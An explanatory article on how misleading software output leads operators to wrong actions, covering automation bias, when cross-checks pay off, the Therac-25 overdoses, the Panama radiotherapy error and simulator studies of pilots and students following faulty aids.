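# Misleading software output: how operators come to act on wrong information

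## Why operators rely on software displays, and when they should check them

Misleading software output is information from a computer system that is false, out of date, unclear or missing, and that leads someone to do the wrong thing. The problem arises wherever people run a process they cannot observe directly. A radiotherapy technician cannot see the radiation beam, a pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon, and a branch manager cannot see what a distant server does to the branch's computerised accounts. All three are *operators*, people who act on software output, as are a doctor reading a computer's diagnosis and an officer choosing targets from a database. Misleading output has contributed to radiation overdoses, a ship's grounding, an airliner's crash and the prosecution of innocent people.

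The software is usually right, and operators would do worse without it, but the hard part is knowing when to check its output against another source.

### From the sensor to the operator's decision

A sensor measures a physical quantity, software converts the measurement into something useful, and a screen shows the result to an operator, who acts on it. For example, the operator of a chemical storage tank may have to stop filling at five metres. A sensor at the bottom measures pressure, and software divides the pressure by the liquid's density and the strength of gravity to get the depth. If an engineer set the density for water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, but the tank now holds a solvent with a density of 800, every reading will be 80% of the true depth. When the screen shows five metres, the liquid is 6.25 metres deep. The operator overfills the tank even though the sensor works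 and the arithmetic is correct. In a clinic or an accounts office, the software starts from a database record instead of a sensor measurement, but the remaining steps are the same.

A wrong value of this sort is the simplest way for output to mislead. A stale value, which was correct earlier, can mislead too. If the sensor's cable breaks and the software keeps the last reading on the screen, the frozen number looks just like a steady level during a pause in filling. The display can also show a command as if it were a measured state. When the operator presses a button to close the inlet valve, a lamp marked "valve closed" lights up, but the lamp takes its signal from the button, so it lights whether or not the valve has moved. Some messages are ambiguous. "LEVEL FAULT" could mean that the liquid has reached a dangerous height or that the sensor needs repair. The absence of an alarm can also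 mislead, because it indicates a safe level only if the high-level alarm works.

Many of these are *silent failures*, faults after which the software keeps producing normal-looking output, or stops producing any, without a clear warning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, wrote that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that pumps harder to make up for a slow leak keeps the level steady until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

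To detect a silent failure, the operator needs a *cross-check*, a comparison of the output with a source that does not depend on the same data, such as a float gauge on the outside of the tank. A second screen in the supervisor's office is not enough because the two screens have a *common source*. A single sensor or database feeds both, so they would agree even if the data were wrong. The operator may also notice a *discrepancy*, an observation that does not fit what the software shows, such as a pump that has run for an hour and a quarter when an hour should have been enough.

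### Why trust is usually reasonable

Operators cannot cross-check everything. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an instrument, for example, but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Trust guides reliance when complete understanding is impractical, as it is for most software. The tank's operator has not read the program and has to go by the instrument's record so far, some notion of how it works, and some notion of what its designers built it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose.

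Past accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a display will be right under new conditions. Operators can't tell from a thousand correct readings in water whether an instrument will read correctly in solvent, but if they know that the software assumes a density, they have a reason to ask whether it is right for the solvent.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define *resolution* as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems, and *specificity* as how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity might trust a tank's temperature reading more than its depth reading, and trust the depth reading only while the tank holds water. An operator whose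 trust is right on average can still be badly wrong about a particular reading.

An earlier paper named the two corresponding failures of use. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, researchers at the Catholic University of America and at the manufacturer Honeywell, called overreliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect *disuse*. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. When the dangerous condition is rare, most alarms are false even if the device is fairly accurate, and operators come to ignore it if its designers didn't account for that rarity when setting its sensitivity. Designers and managers can cause both misuse and disuse through what Parasuraman and Riley called *abuse*, which means automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

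### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated output too much weight when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly and notes evidence of it among users of both AI and older automation. The bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes a *commission error* by doing something wrong because the software's output indicated that they should. For example, the operator opens the drain because the screen shows an overfull tank, even though the float gauge shows it half empty. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the software did not flag a problem. For example, the float stands at six metres, but the operator leaves the pump running because no alarm sounds.

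Both errors come from habits that serve operators well when the system works. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, linked the errors to two behaviours: compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance in a narrow sense, which is not acting when no warning comes. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors.

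*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Alberdi and colleagues objected to the word partly because it suggests a smug or lazy operator. They described ways that operators can make omission errors without trusting the software too much. False prompts take time to dismiss, and an operator who is short of time searches less of the raw data. An operator may also, without quite noticing, demand stronger evidence before acting. A borderline sign that would have worried someone working without the software then seems safe to leave because the software has not marked it. Some of the researchers they cite argue that busy operators know the aid is unreliable and depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other tasks.

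*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise describes overreliance as typically unintentional. If so, urging operators to be vigilant addresses only some of the causes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) looks for the others in the design of the system, the rules and training of the organisation that uses it, and the user's experience and confidence.

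### Bainbridge's irony

Monitoring an automatic system is difficult even for an operator who means to watch closely. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement erodes the abilities an operator needs to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people readily recall only what they use often. An operator in continuous control also knows the plant's current state, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it. An operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Yet an emergency demands more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

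Operators must take over when automation fails, yet they no longer practise running the system, and they get less practice as the automation improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental problem is that if a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, no person can verify those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which they still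 do when the computer fails silently.

### When a check is worth its cost

Since constant watching is beyond anyone, the operator has to choose moments for a proper cross-check. A check is worth making when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *H* the harm that would follow from acting on it, *d* the chance that the check finds the error in time to prevent that harm, and *C* the cost of the check. Suppose that an overflow costs £50,000, that walking out to the float gauge costs £100 in labour and delay, and that the gauge reveals a wrong display 90% of the time. If the display is wrong on one occasion in 1,000, the walk saves £45 on average (0.001 × £50,000 × 0.9), and the operator does better to stay put. The break-even point is an error probability of about 0.22%, or one in 450. An operator who never walks out to a display this reliable is not complacent,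 so long as nothing else suggests a fault.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derived nearly the same condition for chains of AI programs that pass work to one another. In their model a check is worthwhile if its cost is no more than the penalty for an error, times the chance that the incoming work contains one, times the check's catch rate, scaled down by the chance that the next step spoils the work anyway. Their model also covers a low-cost check that depends on a tool that may have degraded, so that *d* falls just when *p* matters. In the simplest version, once the evidence of degradation is strong enough, the best course is to drop the low-cost check rather than repeat it, and either use an independent one or, if that would cost more than it saves, make no check.

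The calculation should also include false alarms. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an expected-value test for assigning a detection task to a person or a machine. The test requires the rates of both misses and false alarms, the prior probability of failure, and the cost of each outcome. If the float gauge sometimes sticks and causes needless shutdowns, the cost of those shutdowns is a reason against walking out to check it.

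Checks that take more effort tend to be more likely to succeed. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a quick look catches conspicuous errors, while deeper ones require independent recomputation, comparison with outside sources or an expert's opinion. A tool's design also affects the effort required. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that if an AI tool in a regulated firm gives no indication of its confidence, a reviewer has no basis for checking less than all of its output.

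Operators rarely know the remaining quantity, *p*, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks drafts written by AI. A defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but loses ten hours if the worker misses it. Checking saves time overall when more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. If the true rate is well above that, a worker who thinks it is a tenth of its real value loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the later damage. A worker who thinks it is ten times its real value loses about seven.

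In the same model, a more accurate AI does not at first reduce the share of defects that get through, because the worker responds by checking less. The share stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. To show with 95% confidence that the AI has reached that point, the worker would need 352 checked drafts in a row without a defect. For the tank, which has a lower break-even point, the operator would need about 1,350 readings, all checked against the float gauge and found correct. An operator's impression that the display "has always been fine" rarely rests on that many checks, because most of the readings behind it went unchecked.

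### How discrepancies add up

A discrepancy changes *p*. Suppose again that the tank's display is wrong on one occasion in 1,000. The operator has several rough indications of the true level, such as the pumping time, the meter on the delivery lorry and the sound of the filling. Each conflicts with the display 90% of the time when the display is wrong and 10% when it is right. The numbers for ten million occasions are as follows.

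| Discrepancies in a row | Occasions with the display wrong | Occasions with the display right | Probability that the display is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9,000 | 999,000 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 99,900 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 9,990 | 42% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 999 | 87% |

Each discrepancy multiplies the odds of an error by nine, the ratio of 90% to 10%. This follows from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. An indication that agrees with the display divides the odds by nine, so three discrepancies and one agreement leave the probability of an error at 7.5%.

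After a single discrepancy, the display is still right more than 99 times in 100. An operator who blames a worn pump for the long pumping time will nearly always be correct, and will learn from experience that such explanations are usually right. The operator makes a mistake if they then explain away a second discrepancy as if the first had not happened, and go back to treating the display as 99% certain. Four discrepancies in four observations would occur once in 10,000 occasions if the display is right, but about two times in three if it is wrong. Someone has to keep count of the discrepancies, which is harder when different people or shifts make the observations.

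Checking a display can be worthwhile even when it is probably right. After one discrepancy, the probability of an error rises to 0.9%, four times the break-even point. Walking to the gauge costs £100 but saves about £400 on average.

The table assumes that the discrepancies are independent, so that one does not make another more likely, both when the display is right and when it is wrong. This assumption is often false. For example, an open side pipe that diverts some of the liquid to another tank would both lengthen the pumping time and raise the lorry's meter reading, even though the display is correct. If the chance of a second discrepancy after the first is 50% instead of 10% when the display is right, two discrepancies raise the probability that the display is wrong only to 1.6%. If a second discrepancy always follows the first, whether the display is right or wrong, it adds no information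 and the probability stays at 0.9%.

The same arithmetic applies when two displays agree. The screen in the supervisor's office matches the operator's screen whether the depth on both is right or wrong, so checking it may reassure the operator but doesn't change the odds that the depth is right. Whether a check is independent also depends on the fault. A second pressure sensor with its own cable would reveal a break in the first cable, but not the wrong density, because the software would use the same density to convert both pressures and would show the same false depth twice.

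## Therac-25: patients overdosed while the screen showed too little dose

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. In the best-documented accidents, the console displayed little or no dose, and the operator switched the beam on again. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine, and eleven clinics installed one. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

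Doses are in rads, the unit of absorbed radiation in use at the time. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads to a small part of the body. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons, which clinics used in two ways. For tumours near the surface, the electrons went straight into the patient at energies of 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV). The raw beam was concentrated enough to destroy tissue, so magnets swept it across the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the electrons first struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evened out the X-ray beam. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment.

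A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, it held the scanning magnets and an ion chamber, the instrument that measures the dose. In the X-ray position, it held the target, the flattener and another ion chamber. A third position, "field light", held a mirror that directed ordinary light onto the patient so that staff could line up the treatment. It had no ion chamber because nobody expected a beam in that position.

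If the accelerator ran at the X-ray current while the turntable was in either of its other two positions, no target or flattener lay between the electrons and the patient, and the dose could be fatal. Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from starting when the equipment is out of place. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software instead. Its computer moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches, and allowed or blocked the beam. The operator sat outside the shielded room and learned the machine's state from a text terminal.

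### Hamilton, July 1985

On 26 July 1985 a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th Therac-25 treatment for cervical cancer. The operator started the beam, and the machine shut down after five seconds. The console showed an "H-tilt" error and the messages "no dose" and "treatment pause".

A "treatment suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a pause, the milder kind of shutdown, the operator could resume treatment with the same settings by pressing the "P" key, for "proceed". According to the display, the patient had not yet had her dose, so the operator pressed "P". The machine paused again, and the operator kept resuming treatment, four times in all. The console showed "no dose" every time. After the fifth pause the machine went into suspend, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong with it.

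The woman described a burning sensation in her hip, an "electric tingling shock." The clinic treated six more patients that day. She came back three days later with pain and swelling, and the staff, now suspecting an overdose, took the machine out of service. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. If she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

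Anyone in the treatment room could cross-check the turntable's position by looking at it. After the accident, AECL told users to do this before each treatment, and told four American clinics to stop if an H-tilt message appeared with an incorrect dose. AECL did not mention in its letter to those clinics that a patient had been hurt. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the position switches. They changed the design so that the computer could tolerate a failed switch. AECL then told users to return to normal procedures, which ended the visual check.

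In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a more lasting fix, a potentiometer that would sense the turntable's position and report it independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same thing in November. It also wanted dose-rate faults to suspend treatment, so that nobody could resume with one key. AECL did not fit the sensor then. It still had these faults only pause treatment, but reduced the number of times an operator could resume from five to three.

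### Tyler, March 1986

The fullest record comes from the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, where the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault. The centre had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years. On 21 March 1986 a man came in for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. The operator left him face down on the table, closed the door and sat down at the console.

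The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready". She pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

After a moment the machine shut down. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", and the dose display showed 6 monitor units (a measure of the machine's output) instead of the 202 the operator had requested. A sheet on the side of the machine listed Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, but the centre had no document that explained the phrase. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. There were apparently 196 units still to give, so the operator pressed "P". The machine stopped again with the same message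 and low reading.

Inside the room, the man had felt a thump and heat, as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and had heard a buzzing sound. After eight ordinary treatments, he knew something was wrong. He was getting up to find help when the operator resumed treatment, and he felt a shock through his arm. He pounded on the door. The operator could normally see and hear patients over a video link and an intercom, but that day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

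Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died of complications five months later.

Everyone who investigated the incident at the time found a less serious explanation or none. A doctor saw intense reddening and suspected an electric shock. Hager found the machine's calibration within specification, but this check could only show that the machine gave the right dose when its settings agreed with one another. The centre kept treating patients for the rest of the day. Two AECL engineers then ran tests for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found no sign of one. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April.

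Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The intercom was working by then, and she heard him moaning. She went in, then fetched Hager, who immediately took the machine out of service. The man died three weeks later. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Hager repeated it until the malfunction reappeared. It appeared only when the edit was made quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer reported that he could not reproduce the error, and Hager told him that he needed to type faster.

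### What happened inside the program

Several parts of the Therac-25's program ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables. One part recorded the beam type and energy that the operator typed. A second used that record to set the accelerator, and a third used it to position the turntable.

Once the operator had typed "x", the second part looked up the settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but because of a coding error it checked only during the first of the several short delays that made up the eight seconds. It then checked whether the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, and if so treated the prescription as complete, even if the operator had since gone back up to change something.

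If an operator went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom within eight seconds, the screen therefore showed an electron treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the accelerator kept its X-ray settings. This was a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. "Verified" meant only that the settings the operator had made by hand in the treatment room matched the entries at the console. The program appears to have had no check for a mismatch between the accelerator and the turntable.

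Practised typists were more likely than beginners to trigger the fault, so an operator's long experience with the machine increased the risk of an accident.

A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. During set-up, the program repeatedly ran a routine that added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was stored in one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient, and gave the command to move it back just when the counter was at zero. The beam came on at full strength with only the mirror in its path.

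The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P" to proceed. When the machine paused again, the display still showed only 7 rads, the total from two earlier exposures for positioning films. The patient was prescribed 86 rads for the whole session but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April from complications of the overdose.

### Why the dose display read low

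An ion chamber measures radiation by collecting the electric charge that the radiation releases in a gas. When the radiation is too intense, much of that charge recombines before the chamber can collect it, and the reading falls far below the true dose, an effect called saturation. The unspread beam at Tyler saturated the Therac-25's chambers, so the console showed an enormous overdose as a small underdose. Hager's own chamber also saturated when he first measured the fault, and it read 804 rads. After he realised this and adjusted the chamber, he measured over 4,000 rads. AECL later measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

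Hager wrote instructions for reproducing the fault, which the teaching website Computing Cases published as *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a Therac-25 Linear Accelerator*. They describe a machine set to 250 rads a minute. For three or four seconds after the operator starts the beam, the dose displays show nothing. The dose rate then reads 550 to 575 for one cycle and drops to zero, and both dose counters move by only six units. That brief reading is the only sign on the screen of too much radiation. The operator can't rely on the two counters agreeing, because the overload affects both.

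In Yakima the reading was low for a simpler reason, since the field-light position had no ion chamber. The same may be true of Hamilton. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened the same way as Yakima's, but Leveson and Turner could not establish which error had caused it.

### How operators learned to press "P"

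The Therac-25 stopped often, nearly always for harmless reasons. The Tyler operator testified that it frequently reported a low dose rate and that staff would turn it back on. She had also seen "V-tilt", "H-tilt" and other messages, too many to remember. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. Many faults appeared only as the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation.

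The Tyler operator said that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her training had encouraged this, because her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible. Every harmless pause seemed to confirm that belief. This resembles the pattern in Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms, described in the previous section, but the operators here had a further reason to carry on. The display showed an underdose, and the machine classified the fault as a pause, which marked it as minor.

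Checking on the patient after each pause would have been worthwhile in principle. Suppose that one pause in 10,000 accompanied an overdose and that a visit to the treatment room took two minutes. Staff would spend about 330 hours for each overdose they discovered, which is little time to spend to save a life. But a therapist who had 40 pauses in a day would spend 80 minutes on these visits and almost never find anything wrong. The visit would also come too late to prevent the first exposure, which at Tyler took less than a second, though it could have prevented the second exposure there and the last four at Hamilton.

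### The manufacturer's own trust in its software

AECL trusted the software more than its customers did, and with less justification. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25, relying on the computer to monitor the hardware. One programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, but when questioned said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

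AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors. The company put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying either figure. After the Hamilton accident, it wrote to hospitals that its new switch design had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but told the FDA that it could only suspect what had caused the accident.

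These figures affected what clinics believed. In December 1985, more than a year before the counter error, another patient at Yakima developed a striped red burn on her hip. The staff considered the slots in the machine's blocking trays, which could have made such a pattern, but they had already thrown the trays away. They ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why its machine could not have caused the injury and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety had kept the staff from believing there was an overdose.

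AECL had heard of similar cases before the first Tyler accident, though according to Hager, its staff told him afterward that they knew of no overdoses. It knew about the Hamilton case, and a patient in Marietta, Georgia, had sued it in November 1985. She had felt "red-hot" heat during treatment that June and told the technician that he had burned her, which he said was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fail to spread its electron beam, the company's engineers took three days to answer that it could not.

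Each hospital therefore had only one strange burn to explain, which was weak evidence against a machine that had worked thousands of times. AECL was in the best position to compare the cases, and by March 1986 it had reports from four clinics. But it investigated each report, if at all, without considering the earlier ones.

Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), based on the same investigation, argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. That record showed that dangerous faults were rare, but gave no information about what would happen when one occurred.

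### Operator error or machine error?

One could blame the operators. At Tyler, an operator typed the wrong letter and pressed "P" without knowing what the error message meant. She could neither see nor hear her patient. Ed Miller, an FDA official, noted that both the Tyler and the Yakima faults required an operator to act within a very narrow time window.

Leveson and Turner reply that nobody can expect operators to verify software without giving them a way to detect its errors. The Tyler accident supports this. The operator noticed her typing mistake and corrected it with the editing function that AECL had provided, and the screen showed the correction. The display then showed too low a dose, which made resuming treatment look right. No manual available to her linked Malfunction 54 to an overdose. The broken intercom is harder to excuse, because it was one of only two ways she could have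 learned that the patient was in distress, but a clinic that treats patients without a working one shares the responsibility. Automation bias describes her behaviour poorly, since she had almost no evidence against the display.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the Therac-25's at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. He found that their unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. The machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so no patient was hurt.

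This comparison supports Leveson and Turner's view that the confusing interface was "really a side issue". Clearer messages might have prevented the repeated exposures, but a hardware interlock would have prevented the first one as well. It would also have protected patients from errors nobody had yet found, such as the one in the Yakima counter.

### What changed after the accidents

AECL first wrote to clinics telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter didn't explain why or describe the defect or the danger. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL was still revising that plan when the counter error injured the patient in Yakima. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had the company advise clinics to stop routine use of the machine, and the advice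 stood until August.

Under the final plan, any dose-related interruption suspended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings. AECL replaced the numbered codes with meaningful messages. It also added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Finally, it fitted the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in 1985, which showed operators the turntable's position and gave them a day-to-day cross-check.

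The clinics had formed a user group in 1986, and its members pressed for several of these changes. Before then they had learned of one another's accidents mainly by word of mouth. American law at the time required manufacturers to report serious injuries, but Congress did not extend that duty to hospitals until 1990.

Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in her review *The Therac-25* that similar overdoses were still happening. In some of them, operators could not see error messages or could not respond to them, and were blamed for what was a design fault. She also judged the FDA's later regulation of medical software to be weak.

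### Panama, 2000–2001: a check that nobody made

Therac-25 operators had no practical way to check the dose, but staff at Panama's National Oncology Institute could have checked theirs with a hand calculation. The manual for their software told them to verify the software's results independently.

The institute's physicists used planning software to calculate how long each patient should spend under a radiation beam. The software accepted at most four blocks to shield healthy tissue for each beam direction, but an oncologist wanted five. In August 2000 the physicists found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one, by tracing all the inner edges and then all the outer edges. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) found that tracing both loops in the same direction roughly doubled the calculated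 treatment time, while tracing them in opposite directions gave the correct time. The software drew the blocks correctly in both cases and gave no warning.

The error affected 28 patients. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports that 478 patients were treated for pelvic cancers in the same period. By the time the IAEA team arrived in May 2001, eight of the 28 had died, at least five of them probably from radiation.

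Oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in November 2000 and asked the physicists to review the charts. The physicists found nothing. Two of them routinely signed each chart, but they checked only that someone had copied the computer's figures correctly and assumed the figures were right. In February 2001 outside auditors, whom nobody had told about the new method, tested the software with a single block and found the dose accurate to within 2.1%. The physicists identified the error in March.

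A hand calculation for any of the 28 patients would have exposed the error, as would a comparison with similar patients, whose treatment times were about half as long. The IAEA team noted that the department treated 70 to 80 patients a day and was split between two hospitals, which may have made staff less likely to notice.

In June 2001 the IAEA alerted national authorities and urged that hospitals check the computer's calculated dose by hand for every patient before the first treatment. It also recommended that hospitals test any new procedure before using it, and that manufacturers make planning software warn users who don't follow the instructions.

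## False engine fires and other simulator experiments

The Therac-25 operator at Tyler had almost no evidence against her display. Psychologists have studied the opposite case, in which an automated aid is wrong while correct instruments are visible. They program the aid's errors into a simulator and count how many people follow it. The experiments described here date from 1992 to 2012, and the aids were simple programs that gave scripted warnings and advice. The error rates in these experiments don't carry over to today's AI systems, but the results show how people can act on wrong information even when the correct information is on the screen.

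### Which engine to shut down

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews in a flight simulator an emergency in which the automation indicated that one engine was badly damaged, while the ordinary gauges pointed to the other. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's state automatically. According to the trade publication Aviation Today (March 2000), 75% of crews with the electronic checklist shut down the engine the automation had indicated, compared with 25% of those with paper. The 50-point difference is a better measure of the automation's effect than the 75%, because the emergency also misled some crews who had only paper.

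### A fire on one display

Mosier then joined Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, in a NASA-supported research programme. *Automation Bias*, which they published with colleagues in 1998, reported on professional pilots of highly automated airliners. The pilots flew simulated trips between Los Angeles and San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded them that five indications besides the central alerting display could confirm an engine fire. During one flight that display showed a fire warning, but the other indications stayed normal.

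Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, according to Aviation Today, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They already knew the right procedure, so teaching it again would probably have made little difference.

The pilots arguably had reason to act quickly, because a real fire can spread while the crew investigates and an airliner can fly with one engine off. But checking only required a glance at the instruments in front of them, and their questionnaire answers contradicted what they had done.

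Some pilots also remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. They had apparently filled in what usually accompanies a fire. An operator may therefore honestly tell an accident investigator that the screen showed more evidence for a decision than it did, so the investigator needs a recording to check the account against.

### Students who knew that the gauges were right

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, described a simpler experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others. The researchers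 had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards, all the students with the aid remembered that the gauges and map were accurate.

On average, students with the aid still followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, a commission error rate of 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Students with the aid also missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events.

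The table gives the average number of correct responses. The third-row figure for students without the aid comes from subtracting the other rows from their total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students did better overall with the aid than without it. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five to stop being useful. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, but in an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine matters far more than missing a point on the map.

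The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its false instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Part of the 65% may reflect a preference for doing something over doing nothing, because the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges generally indicated a different one or none. To separate this preference from trust in the computer, Skitka gave other students written dilemmas in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. In a story about a damaged aircraft, both sources recommended an action, and 70 students showed no overall preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. In a story about a nuclear reactor,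 only one source recommended a shutdown, and 61 students leaned towards that source whether it was the computer or the gauges. A third story, about a car, gave a similar result when it was safe to pull over.

Operators may therefore favor a warning over a normal reading simply because the warning calls for action. This could also have influenced the pilots who shut down an engine, but it cannot explain the results of the checklist study, in which both sources pointed to a damaged engine.

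Skitka concluded from the stories that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they see it and discount it. But the stories stated both readings in the text, where students could hardly miss them. This would also have helped someone who normally looks at a gauge without registering what it shows. The gauges in the simulator were always visible, so Skitka could not tell who had looked at them.

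### What happens inside a commission error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, solved this problem by hiding the readings. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something failed, an alarm came on and an aid offered a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. To check the diagnosis, a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer recorded every click. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, and the most complex faults also required trying out a control.

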